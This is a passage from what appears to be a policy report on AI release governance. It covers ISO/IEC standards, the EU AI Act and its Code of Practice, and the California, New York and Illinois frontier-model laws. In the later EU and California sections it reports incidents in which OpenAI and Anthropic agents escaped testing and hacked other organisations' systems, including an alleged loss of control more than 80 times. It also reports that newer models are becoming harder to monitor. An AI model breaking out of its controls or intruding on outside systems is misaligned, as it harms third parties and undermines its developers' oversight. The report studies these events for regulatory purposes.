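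The standard also requires designated managers to approve the residual risks. An organisation that follows it therefore has most of a release gate: evidence, a criterion, a decider and a record. But the organisation chooses the criterion itself. The invented developer in the first section allowed 2 failures in 200 dangerous requests. A second developer could allow 40, document its reasons and have its managers sign off. An auditor might object that a 20 per cent failure rate is not "appropriate", but the standard gives no figure to support the objection.

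ISO/IEC 5338, also from 2023, adapts ordinary software life-cycle processes to AI. In the process it calls transition, the organisation installs the system where it will operate and confirms that it works there. The standard adds continuous validation, because an AI system that worked at release may perform worse as its data or surroundings change. It helps an organisation structure the work, but it doesn't set a pass mark either.

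### What the certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to the management system, not to any model. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, including their auditors' competence in AI. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems.

Certification starts with a two-stage audit. The auditors first check whether the organisation is ready, largely from its documents, and then whether it follows its own procedures. They return at least once a year, and the organisation must renew the certificate after three years. For a recent release, an auditor might ask to see the deployment plan, the test results and the signature, but does not have to repeat the tests. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certified companies from using the certification mark in a way that suggests a product has passed.

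Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, because its tests could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The release was compatible with the certificate, because Anthropic had found a possible danger, added safeguards and documented the decision, as a management system is meant to ensure. But a customer who knew only about the certificate would have needed the system card to learn of the danger and whether the safeguards were strong enough.

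### European standards and the presumption of conformity

In the EU, a standard can have legal effect. According to the European Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission asks one or more of the three recognised European standards organisations to write a standard. The Commission then reviews the text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

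Publication creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that a high-risk AI system that conforms to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, as the European Commission explains in its request for the AI standards. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then prove compliance entirely by other means. The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers, and an authority can still challenge the presumption if it has evidence that the company has broken the law.

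Two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the AI standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. Its first standard to support the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management, which many documents still call by its draft name, prEN 18286. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. The law firm Arthur Cox advises in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026) that providers who implement the standard will be presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system.

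A company that sells software for ranking job applicants could use EN 18286 to show that it has proper procedures for testing and documentation. Following the standard would not show that the software ranks people fairly, because other articles of the Act cover the system itself. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard focuses on high-risk uses such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and EN 18286 does not determine whether they may release their models.

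ISO/IEC 42001 also became a European standard in 2026, as the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) shows. That did not give it the same legal effect as EN 18286, the first AI standard to be referenced in the Official Journal, because the presumption of compliance depends on such a reference. A company therefore cannot rely on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for a presumption that it complies with Article 17.

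The standards that deal most directly with a system's safety are further from completion. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, went to national standards bodies as a draft for comment in May. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), on keeping logs, was also still a draft at mid-year. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the EU postponed the legal duties for high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products to 2 August 2028, to allow time for the necessary standards to be ready. Companies can therefore use EN 18286 to prepare more than a year before the duty it supports applies.

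To work faster, CEN and CENELEC have also introduced an exceptional measure that lets a draft skip the final formal vote if the national bodies respond positively, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The committee then deals with the national bodies' comments in the next version, so a known fault could remain in the first published text. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent. Transparency matters because the people who draft a harmonised standard help to determine what satisfies the law.

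### Can a standard work without a limit on risk?

The main criticism of these standards is that an organisation can satisfy them with a well-documented decision to accept too much risk. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises the writers of safety standards, a manufacturer assesses a risk, reduces it if it is unacceptable, and assesses it again until the product can be released. The manufacturer cannot tell when to stop until someone has decided how much risk is acceptable.

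Older industries set numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, a limit set by the regulator rather than the manufacturer. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, while one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Most AI standards contain no comparable limits, and they were largely written for narrower systems before general-purpose models became prominent. Frontier developers instead use capability thresholds, which indicate what a model can do but not how likely or severe the resulting harm would be.

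The choice of baseline is also open. Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines can hide a rise in total risk. For example, if a developer accepts each new model as long as it is no more than 10 per cent riskier than the one before, no single decision looks reckless, but after ten steps the latest model could be about 2.6 times as risky as the first.

Defenders of process standards can reply that a numerical limit is useful only if someone can check it. Observation alone is rarely enough, because showing with 95 per cent confidence that the risk of a death is below 1 in 10,000 per plant-year would take about 30,000 plant-years without one. Nuclear engineers instead trace the ways a plant can fail and combine the probabilities of the separate faults. Frontier AI has little of the historical data this calculation needs, particularly for rare disasters. If a committee chose a limit today,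 probably nobody could test a model against it.

Even without better measurements, process standards can require a developer to write down its criteria, name the people who decide and keep the results, so that an auditor can catch it breaking its own rules. An auditor could find a fault like Anthropic's late round of tests without knowing how dangerous the model was. If measurement improves, a standards committee can add a numerical limit to procedures that companies already follow.

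This is a good reason to leave out a number, but it doesn't excuse the other gaps. Even without better measurement, a committee could require a developer to set its release criterion before seeing the test results, treat incomplete evidence as a reason not to release, and publish the level of risk it accepts. ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to the rule on incomplete evidence, since the organisation must meet its own requirements before deployment. But the deployment control does not stop a company from loosening those requirements after a bad result, if it documents the change and its managers agree.

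## What must a developer show before putting a model on the EU market?

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for AI systems with high-risk uses. A company that develops a large language model may have to assess and reduce the risks of the model itself. Another company that builds the model into software for ranking job applicants will have to show that the software meets a list of legal requirements, sign a statement declaring that it does, and enter the software in a public database. No authority approves the model's release, and only some high-risk systems need a certificate from an outside body.

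### Which models carry the heavier duties

A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Its provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market. According to the European Commission, the rules apply wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges for the model.

Article 53 applies to nearly all general-purpose AI models. The provider must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. None of these duties requires a safety test. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to RGPD's *Article 55*, the provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, assess and mitigate systemic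 risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for every token, or fragment of text. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion operations, or 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Training the same model on 8 trillion tokens would take 0.96 × 10^25 operations, which is just below it.

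The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the provider can then argue that its model presents no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as presenting systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The threshold determines which duties apply and does not limit what a company may sell.

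These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and providers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks.

### From a list of risks to a decision

Article 55 does not specify how much risk is acceptable. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, offers a procedure for deciding. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers only models with systemic risk. Signatories start by writing a framework for assessing and limiting those risks and sending it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. METR (2025) published a template for this framework, drawing on both the chapter and the companies' voluntary policies.

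For each model, the developer first identifies the risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights, and describe scenarios in which each risk could lead to harm.

The developer then analyses each risk by reviewing past incidents and research, testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating its probability and severity. Qualified external evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. A developer that found nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty.

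This exception weakens a measure that experts rate highly. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which 62 to 87 per cent of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before deployment would effectively reduce that risk.

Next, the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four mandatory risks, it defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. It then explains why a model below a given tier, or above it with certain safeguards, is acceptably safe. The developer must include a safety margin for improvements after the assessment, tests that understated the model's ability, and safeguards that attackers might defeat.

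Under these requirements, the developer in the earlier example couldn't just compare the model's raw score of 44 with the threshold of 50. But the chapter doesn't specify how large the margin must be, and the developer chose the threshold.

A signatory may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them, for example by adding safeguards, and repeat the assessment. It may also have to withhold the model, restrict access or recall it. This commitment covers development and use as well as sale. Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from its own policy in February 2026, but as a signatory it is still committed not to proceed with a model whose systemic risks it judges unacceptable.

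### What goes into the Model Report

The developer sets out its case in a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, which has five main parts.

| Part | What the developer supplies |
|---|---|
| The model | Its design, training, abilities, tendencies, versions and expected uses, and the principles it should follow |
| Reasons for proceeding | A detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margins; the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail; an account of how the company decided and whether outsiders influenced the decision |
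| Risks and safeguards | The results of the risk assessment, random samples from the tests, and the safeguards with their limitations |
| External reports | Available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, or an explanation of why no external evaluator tested the model |
| Wider changes in risk | Anything about the model that affects the risks from AI more generally, such as reasoning that people find harder to follow |

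The requirement that developers state what would undermine their justification is especially useful. A developer that calls a model acceptable because its filters block nearly all requests for help with weapons should name the failure rate at which that argument no longer works. The AI Office could then hold the developer to its own reasoning when someone finds a way around the filters.

External evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, and the developer must respect confidentiality agreements. The AI Office may therefore receive a model report that lacks some evaluators' full reports.

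The developer must submit the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The report may arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer promptly sends an interim report. The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding and the wider changes in risk, but the developer can send the detailed test results later. If those results were alarming, the AI Office could still ask the developer to restrict a hosted model, but a restriction would come too late if the developer had published the weights.

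Developers must update the report when they have reason to think the justification no longer holds. They generally update it at least every six months for their most capable models. Before making a deliberate change that undermines the justification, they must finish the new assessment and update the report.

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Signatories publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken the safeguards. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, so it can be much less detailed than a typical system card. Signatories don't have to publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been assessed.

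### Who signed, and what binds the rest

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the Code's signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign because the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. No Chinese developer appeared on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025.

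Signing the Code gives a developer a recognised way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, but not the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. Article 55 still applies to a developer that doesn't sign, and requires it to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

Whether or not it has signed, the developer makes the release decision. The AI Office does not have to approve the Model Report, or even finish reading it, before the model goes on the market, so a lack of objections doesn't mean approval. In the first section's terms, the report is a first-party attestation addressed to a regulator.

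On 1 December 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that providers may not continue to develop, market or use a model if its systemic risk is unacceptable, according to Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026). Her wording closely follows the Code but is stricter than Article 55, which requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks and contains no explicit ban of this kind. If a company had not signed the Code, the Commission would have to argue that releasing a model with unacceptable risks breaches the duty to mitigate them. That argument seems strong, but no court has ruled on it.

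### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission gained enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million.

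Detailed rules for using these powers followed on 10 August. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the regulation, which covers how providers must give access to a model, how the Commission appoints independent experts and how it conducts proceedings that may end in a fine.

The Commission began by requesting information from more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first letters to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the letters on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, so the earlier date is more likely. Virkkunen said that about ten developers of the most advanced models were asked about safety and about 20 companies were asked about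 copyright and training data (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*).

The safety questions concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent guidance on how to conduct external evaluations, because assessing these models requires enough time and increasing expertise. Lawyers have described the letters' legal force differently. Mätzler reports that they are titled "Simple request for information", which in other areas of EU law usually means a company may decline to answer. Mondaq calls the requests binding and warns of fines for ignoring them. *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, in Diário de Notícias, reports that all the companies replied, so the difference has had no practical effect so far.

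The Commission has paid particular attention to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The Indian Express reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies briefed officials before the incidents became public. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that they also handed over documents voluntarily, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

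On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and said that companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The Commission therefore cannot rely on developers' reports to learn of every incident.

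Some press reports call this an investigation. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in November Virkkunen described requests for information as the usual first step, with formal investigations possible later. The Commission has not announced a fine or a restriction on any model under these powers. It has limited capacity to go further, since the AI Office's safety unit has just over 40 people, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The AI Office has asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk.

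The incidents have also exposed a dispute over the Act's scope. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exempts testing from the Act. But Article 55 requires providers to mitigate risks from a model's development as well as its sale, and Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

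The Commission's case is probably strongest if the company already sells the model that escaped, and weakest if it has never released that model. If the lawyers are right, a developer could cause serious harm with an unreleased model without breaching Article 55, even though it would have to assess the same model carefully before selling it. The Court of Justice of the European Union would ultimately decide.

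### High-risk systems: a declaration, a mark and a register

The rules for high-risk systems follow older EU product law more closely. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these systems include software that scores exams, sorts CVs or assesses credit, and AI safety components in products and infrastructure. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows whether the system meets the Act's requirements. These include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

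For most uses the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, the provider carries out this assessment itself. It checks its quality management system, then examines the technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements. Biometric systems need an assessment by a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a member state) unless the provider has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing assessment for those products, which often involves a notified body.

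The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the system meets the requirements and makes the provider responsible for that claim. The declaration is therefore an attestation in the ISO/IEC sense. The provider must keep it available to national authorities for ten years. The provider also applies the CE marking, the sign on products sold in the EU, which can be digital for software. A provider that later modifies the system substantially must repeat the assessment.

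For most of the separately listed uses, the provider must also register the system in an EU database before putting it on the market. The entry lists the provider's name, the system's purpose, the data it uses, an outline of how it works and whether it is still on the market, and includes a copy of the declaration. A rejected applicant could look up who had vouched for the ranking software and what it was supposed to do, but not how it had performed in tests. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control are registered in a section closed to the public, and critical infrastructure systems are registered nationally.

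None of these duties applies yet. The Council of the EU gave final approval to the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The package postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Systems already on the market will generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, which gives providers a reason to release systems before that date.

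### Self-set limits and confidential reasons

Critics object that under the Code, as under ISO/IEC 42001, developers set the criteria for judging their own models. A developer that loosened a threshold would have to justify the change to the AI Office. The office could challenge the change, but the model might already be on sale by then.

The drafters give a legal reason in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, where they describe the chapter as a voluntary tool that specifies one way to comply with existing obligations. They could not give the AI Office a power of approval that the Act does not contain. The chapter also gives a scientific reason: methods for assessing these models are still developing, and fixed rules could discourage better ones. According to Lexis+, an earlier draft, from March 2025, had already dropped performance indicators to give providers more freedom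 in how they met the safety aims.

This defence of leaving out a common numerical limit will become less convincing as Model Reports accumulate, because the AI Office can now compare how companies set their limits. Signatories have agreed they will often need to adopt at least the state of the art, so the office could ask a company with an unusually loose limit why it does not match its competitors.

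Comparing criteria would not reveal whether the underlying claims are true. In an open letter to the European Council, summarised by Uuk, three AI policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. A false computing power figure just below 10^25 operations could keep a model out of the systemic-risk rules, at least until the Commission designated it as posing systemic risk.

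The other main objection is that outsiders cannot read the Model Reports. The drafters had limited room to make them public, because Article 55 makes information that authorities obtain under it subject to the Act's confidentiality rules. Under the chapter, the regulator therefore gets a nearly complete report and the public gets an edited summary. One advantage is that a developer can tell the AI Office exactly how testers defeated a safeguard without also telling attackers.

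It is harder to justify keeping the general reasons for a release secret. A developer could often publish its acceptance criteria, the size of its safety margin and the conditions that would change its decision without revealing anything dangerous. The chapter doesn't clearly require the public summary to include any of these, and without them an outsider cannot tell whether a developer has kept to its own limits.

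## What do US state laws require when a frontier model is released?

California, New York and Illinois require a developer to report on a frontier model when it releases one, but no state official has to approve the release. California's law, *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), was signed by Governor Gavin Newsom on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Under it, the developer publishes a summary of its reasons for releasing the model on its own website and sends no fuller version to the state. In the EU, the AI Office receives the developer's reasons, and the public gets an edited summary at most. New York and Illinois passed their laws after California and followed its approach.

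### Who has to report

SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would need about 83 trillion tokens of training text to reach 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

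Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer" and has some basic duties. Heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers raised this figure from $100 million to address opponents' concerns. Revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a laboratory with $3 billion from investors and $40 million in sales could train a model as capable as any on the market and still have only the basic duties.

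The heavier duties concern catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. The definition appears to exclude a model that helps hackers shut down a power grid while they direct each step.

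### What the developer publishes on release day

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report under SB 53 must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use, but it does not have to cover safety testing.

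A large frontier developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. It can do so in a system card. These requirements do not include identifying who made the release decision or explaining why that person found the remaining risk acceptable.

To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, so the same report is due whether a company sells hosted access or irreversibly publishes the weights. Giving outsiders access mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. The company has some control over when a modified model needs a new report, because its own framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

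Developers may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

A large developer must separately send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A company that starts using a model internally in January could wait until the end of March to report on it, when the model may already have been in use for three months.

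### When a company's own rules become binding

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, and how it reviews these when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law sets no minimum standard for any of the ten subjects. For example, a company could write that its chief executive weighs the test results and decides, and it would then have to follow only that process.

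A developer can also change its framework. If the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. If a company drops a required safeguard on 1 June and releases a model without it on 2 June, the text appears to let it wait until 1 July to publish the revised framework. Its report on 2 June must still summarise the steps it took under the framework.

The law also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they have followed their frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

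Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that publishes no report breaks the law but can't be fined under it.

### Two bans that did not become law

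California came closer to a release gate in 2024 with SB 1047, which the legislature passed but Newsom vetoed. The bill would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Under SB 53, a developer that finds such a risk must summarise the finding but may release the model if its own framework allows it.

Even SB 1047 would not have been a complete gate, because the developer would have judged whether the risk was unreasonable, and the state could often have challenged that judgement only after release. "Unreasonable" is also vague. Courts apply similar tests in negligence cases, but they can usually refer to past accidents and established trade practice, and they would have had little of either for frontier models.

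New York's RAISE Act originally contained a similar ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after lawmakers had reportedly agreed to amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, *Senate Bill 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026), replaces the original article with one that omits the ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

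From 1 January 2027, the final text instead bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but nothing about a model's abilities or tests. One filing can cover every release for two years. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

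New York's office may matter more than this filing. The New York State Senate text lets the office write rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements, so it could ask for better evidence without a new statute. However, the power to demand information does not allow it to stop a release.

### Illinois adds an auditor

An earlier version of California's SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York also dropped its audit requirement. Illinois kept one in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the yearly audit as the main way the Illinois law goes further than those of California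 and New York.

Latham & Watkins explains that developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year, starting in 2028. Carahsoft, a technology vendor, adds that the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
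|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Report when a model is released | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

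Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from transparency to verification. The auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, which may be lenient. Because the audit is yearly, it can also take place many months after a model is released, which limits its effect on that release. It should have more influence on the next release, particularly if the auditor found that the company had skipped a step.

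California also returned to outside checks in two 2026 bills, SB 813 on independent verification bodies and AB 1405 on the registration of AI auditors. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Newsom signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards but does not name them, so it is unclear from that report whether these two became law. A register would help developers find qualified auditors, and the state could remove bad ones from it, but a register alone would not require any developer to hire an auditor.

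### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had its first public test in early February 2026, about a month after it took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the release as OpenAI's first to be treated as High in cybersecurity, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. For models at that level, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour.

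The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this reading in the system card. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in the model.

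OpenAI also conceded that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project argued that these tests could not rule out such autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous.

OpenAI's handling of the two uncertainties seems inconsistent. It couldn't establish that the model had High capability in cybersecurity, but assumed as a precaution that it did. It couldn't measure autonomy properly either, yet it accepted the reassuring result. OpenAI may be right about what it meant by the rule, but it could have amended the framework before the release instead of explaining the narrower reading in the accompanying document.

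If OpenAI's reading was wrong but reasonable and held in good faith, SB 53's good-faith exemption would protect its statements about compliance. The exemption does not cover the duty to comply with the framework, so a court could find that OpenAI had broken its framework without finding that it had misled anyone.

No court has considered the matter. Nolan reports that the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The office's public actions against OpenAI since then have concerned other events.

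### The Attorney General goes to court under older laws

Those events began with the attack on Hugging Face in July. Fortune (2026) reported that Calvin and the founder of the Midas Project thought the models involved had met OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber ability and so should have triggered the halt in the company's framework. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

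The California Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state has yet to prove these claims. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and pointed to the reports and safeguards OpenAI had produced since the attack.

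The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. One likely reason is that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. Another is that the conduct at issue is testing, which SB 53 covers much less thoroughly than deployment.

The 80 incidents also expose a gap in reporting rules. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident must involve a death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If an agent breaks out of a test and enters another company's system, it may meet none of these conditions, and its developer would then have no duty to report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services.

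### Does disclosure change the decision?

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 after its first year as a critical first step. It argues that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to settle on good rules now, but that waiting leaves the public exposed. The state should therefore let companies design their own precautions, make them disclose the evidence, and give public bodies the means to check it. Singer and his colleagues want California to strengthen the outside evaluation of models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors have an interest in how the law turns out, because one has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

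Checks on compliance are weak so far. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex closely matched that prediction, since a watchdog and a magazine brought it to public attention. California's first official reports on incidents and whistleblowers are not due until January 2027, and they will contain only aggregated, anonymised information.

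A disclosure duty can still affect a release decision before anyone checks compliance. A company that must publish a summary by release day has to do the work it summarises first, and its lawyers will ask whether the release fits the framework. SB 53 also forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report violations to the Attorney General, which makes a breach harder to hide. The Midas Project could compare the framework with the system card only because both were published.

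Releases that went differently because of the law are much harder to find. OpenAI had published a system card as early as 2023, and the California Legislature noted that major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in September fit a framework it had written before SB 53 passed. The law may have made the company follow that framework more carefully, but fear of another attack could have had the same effect.

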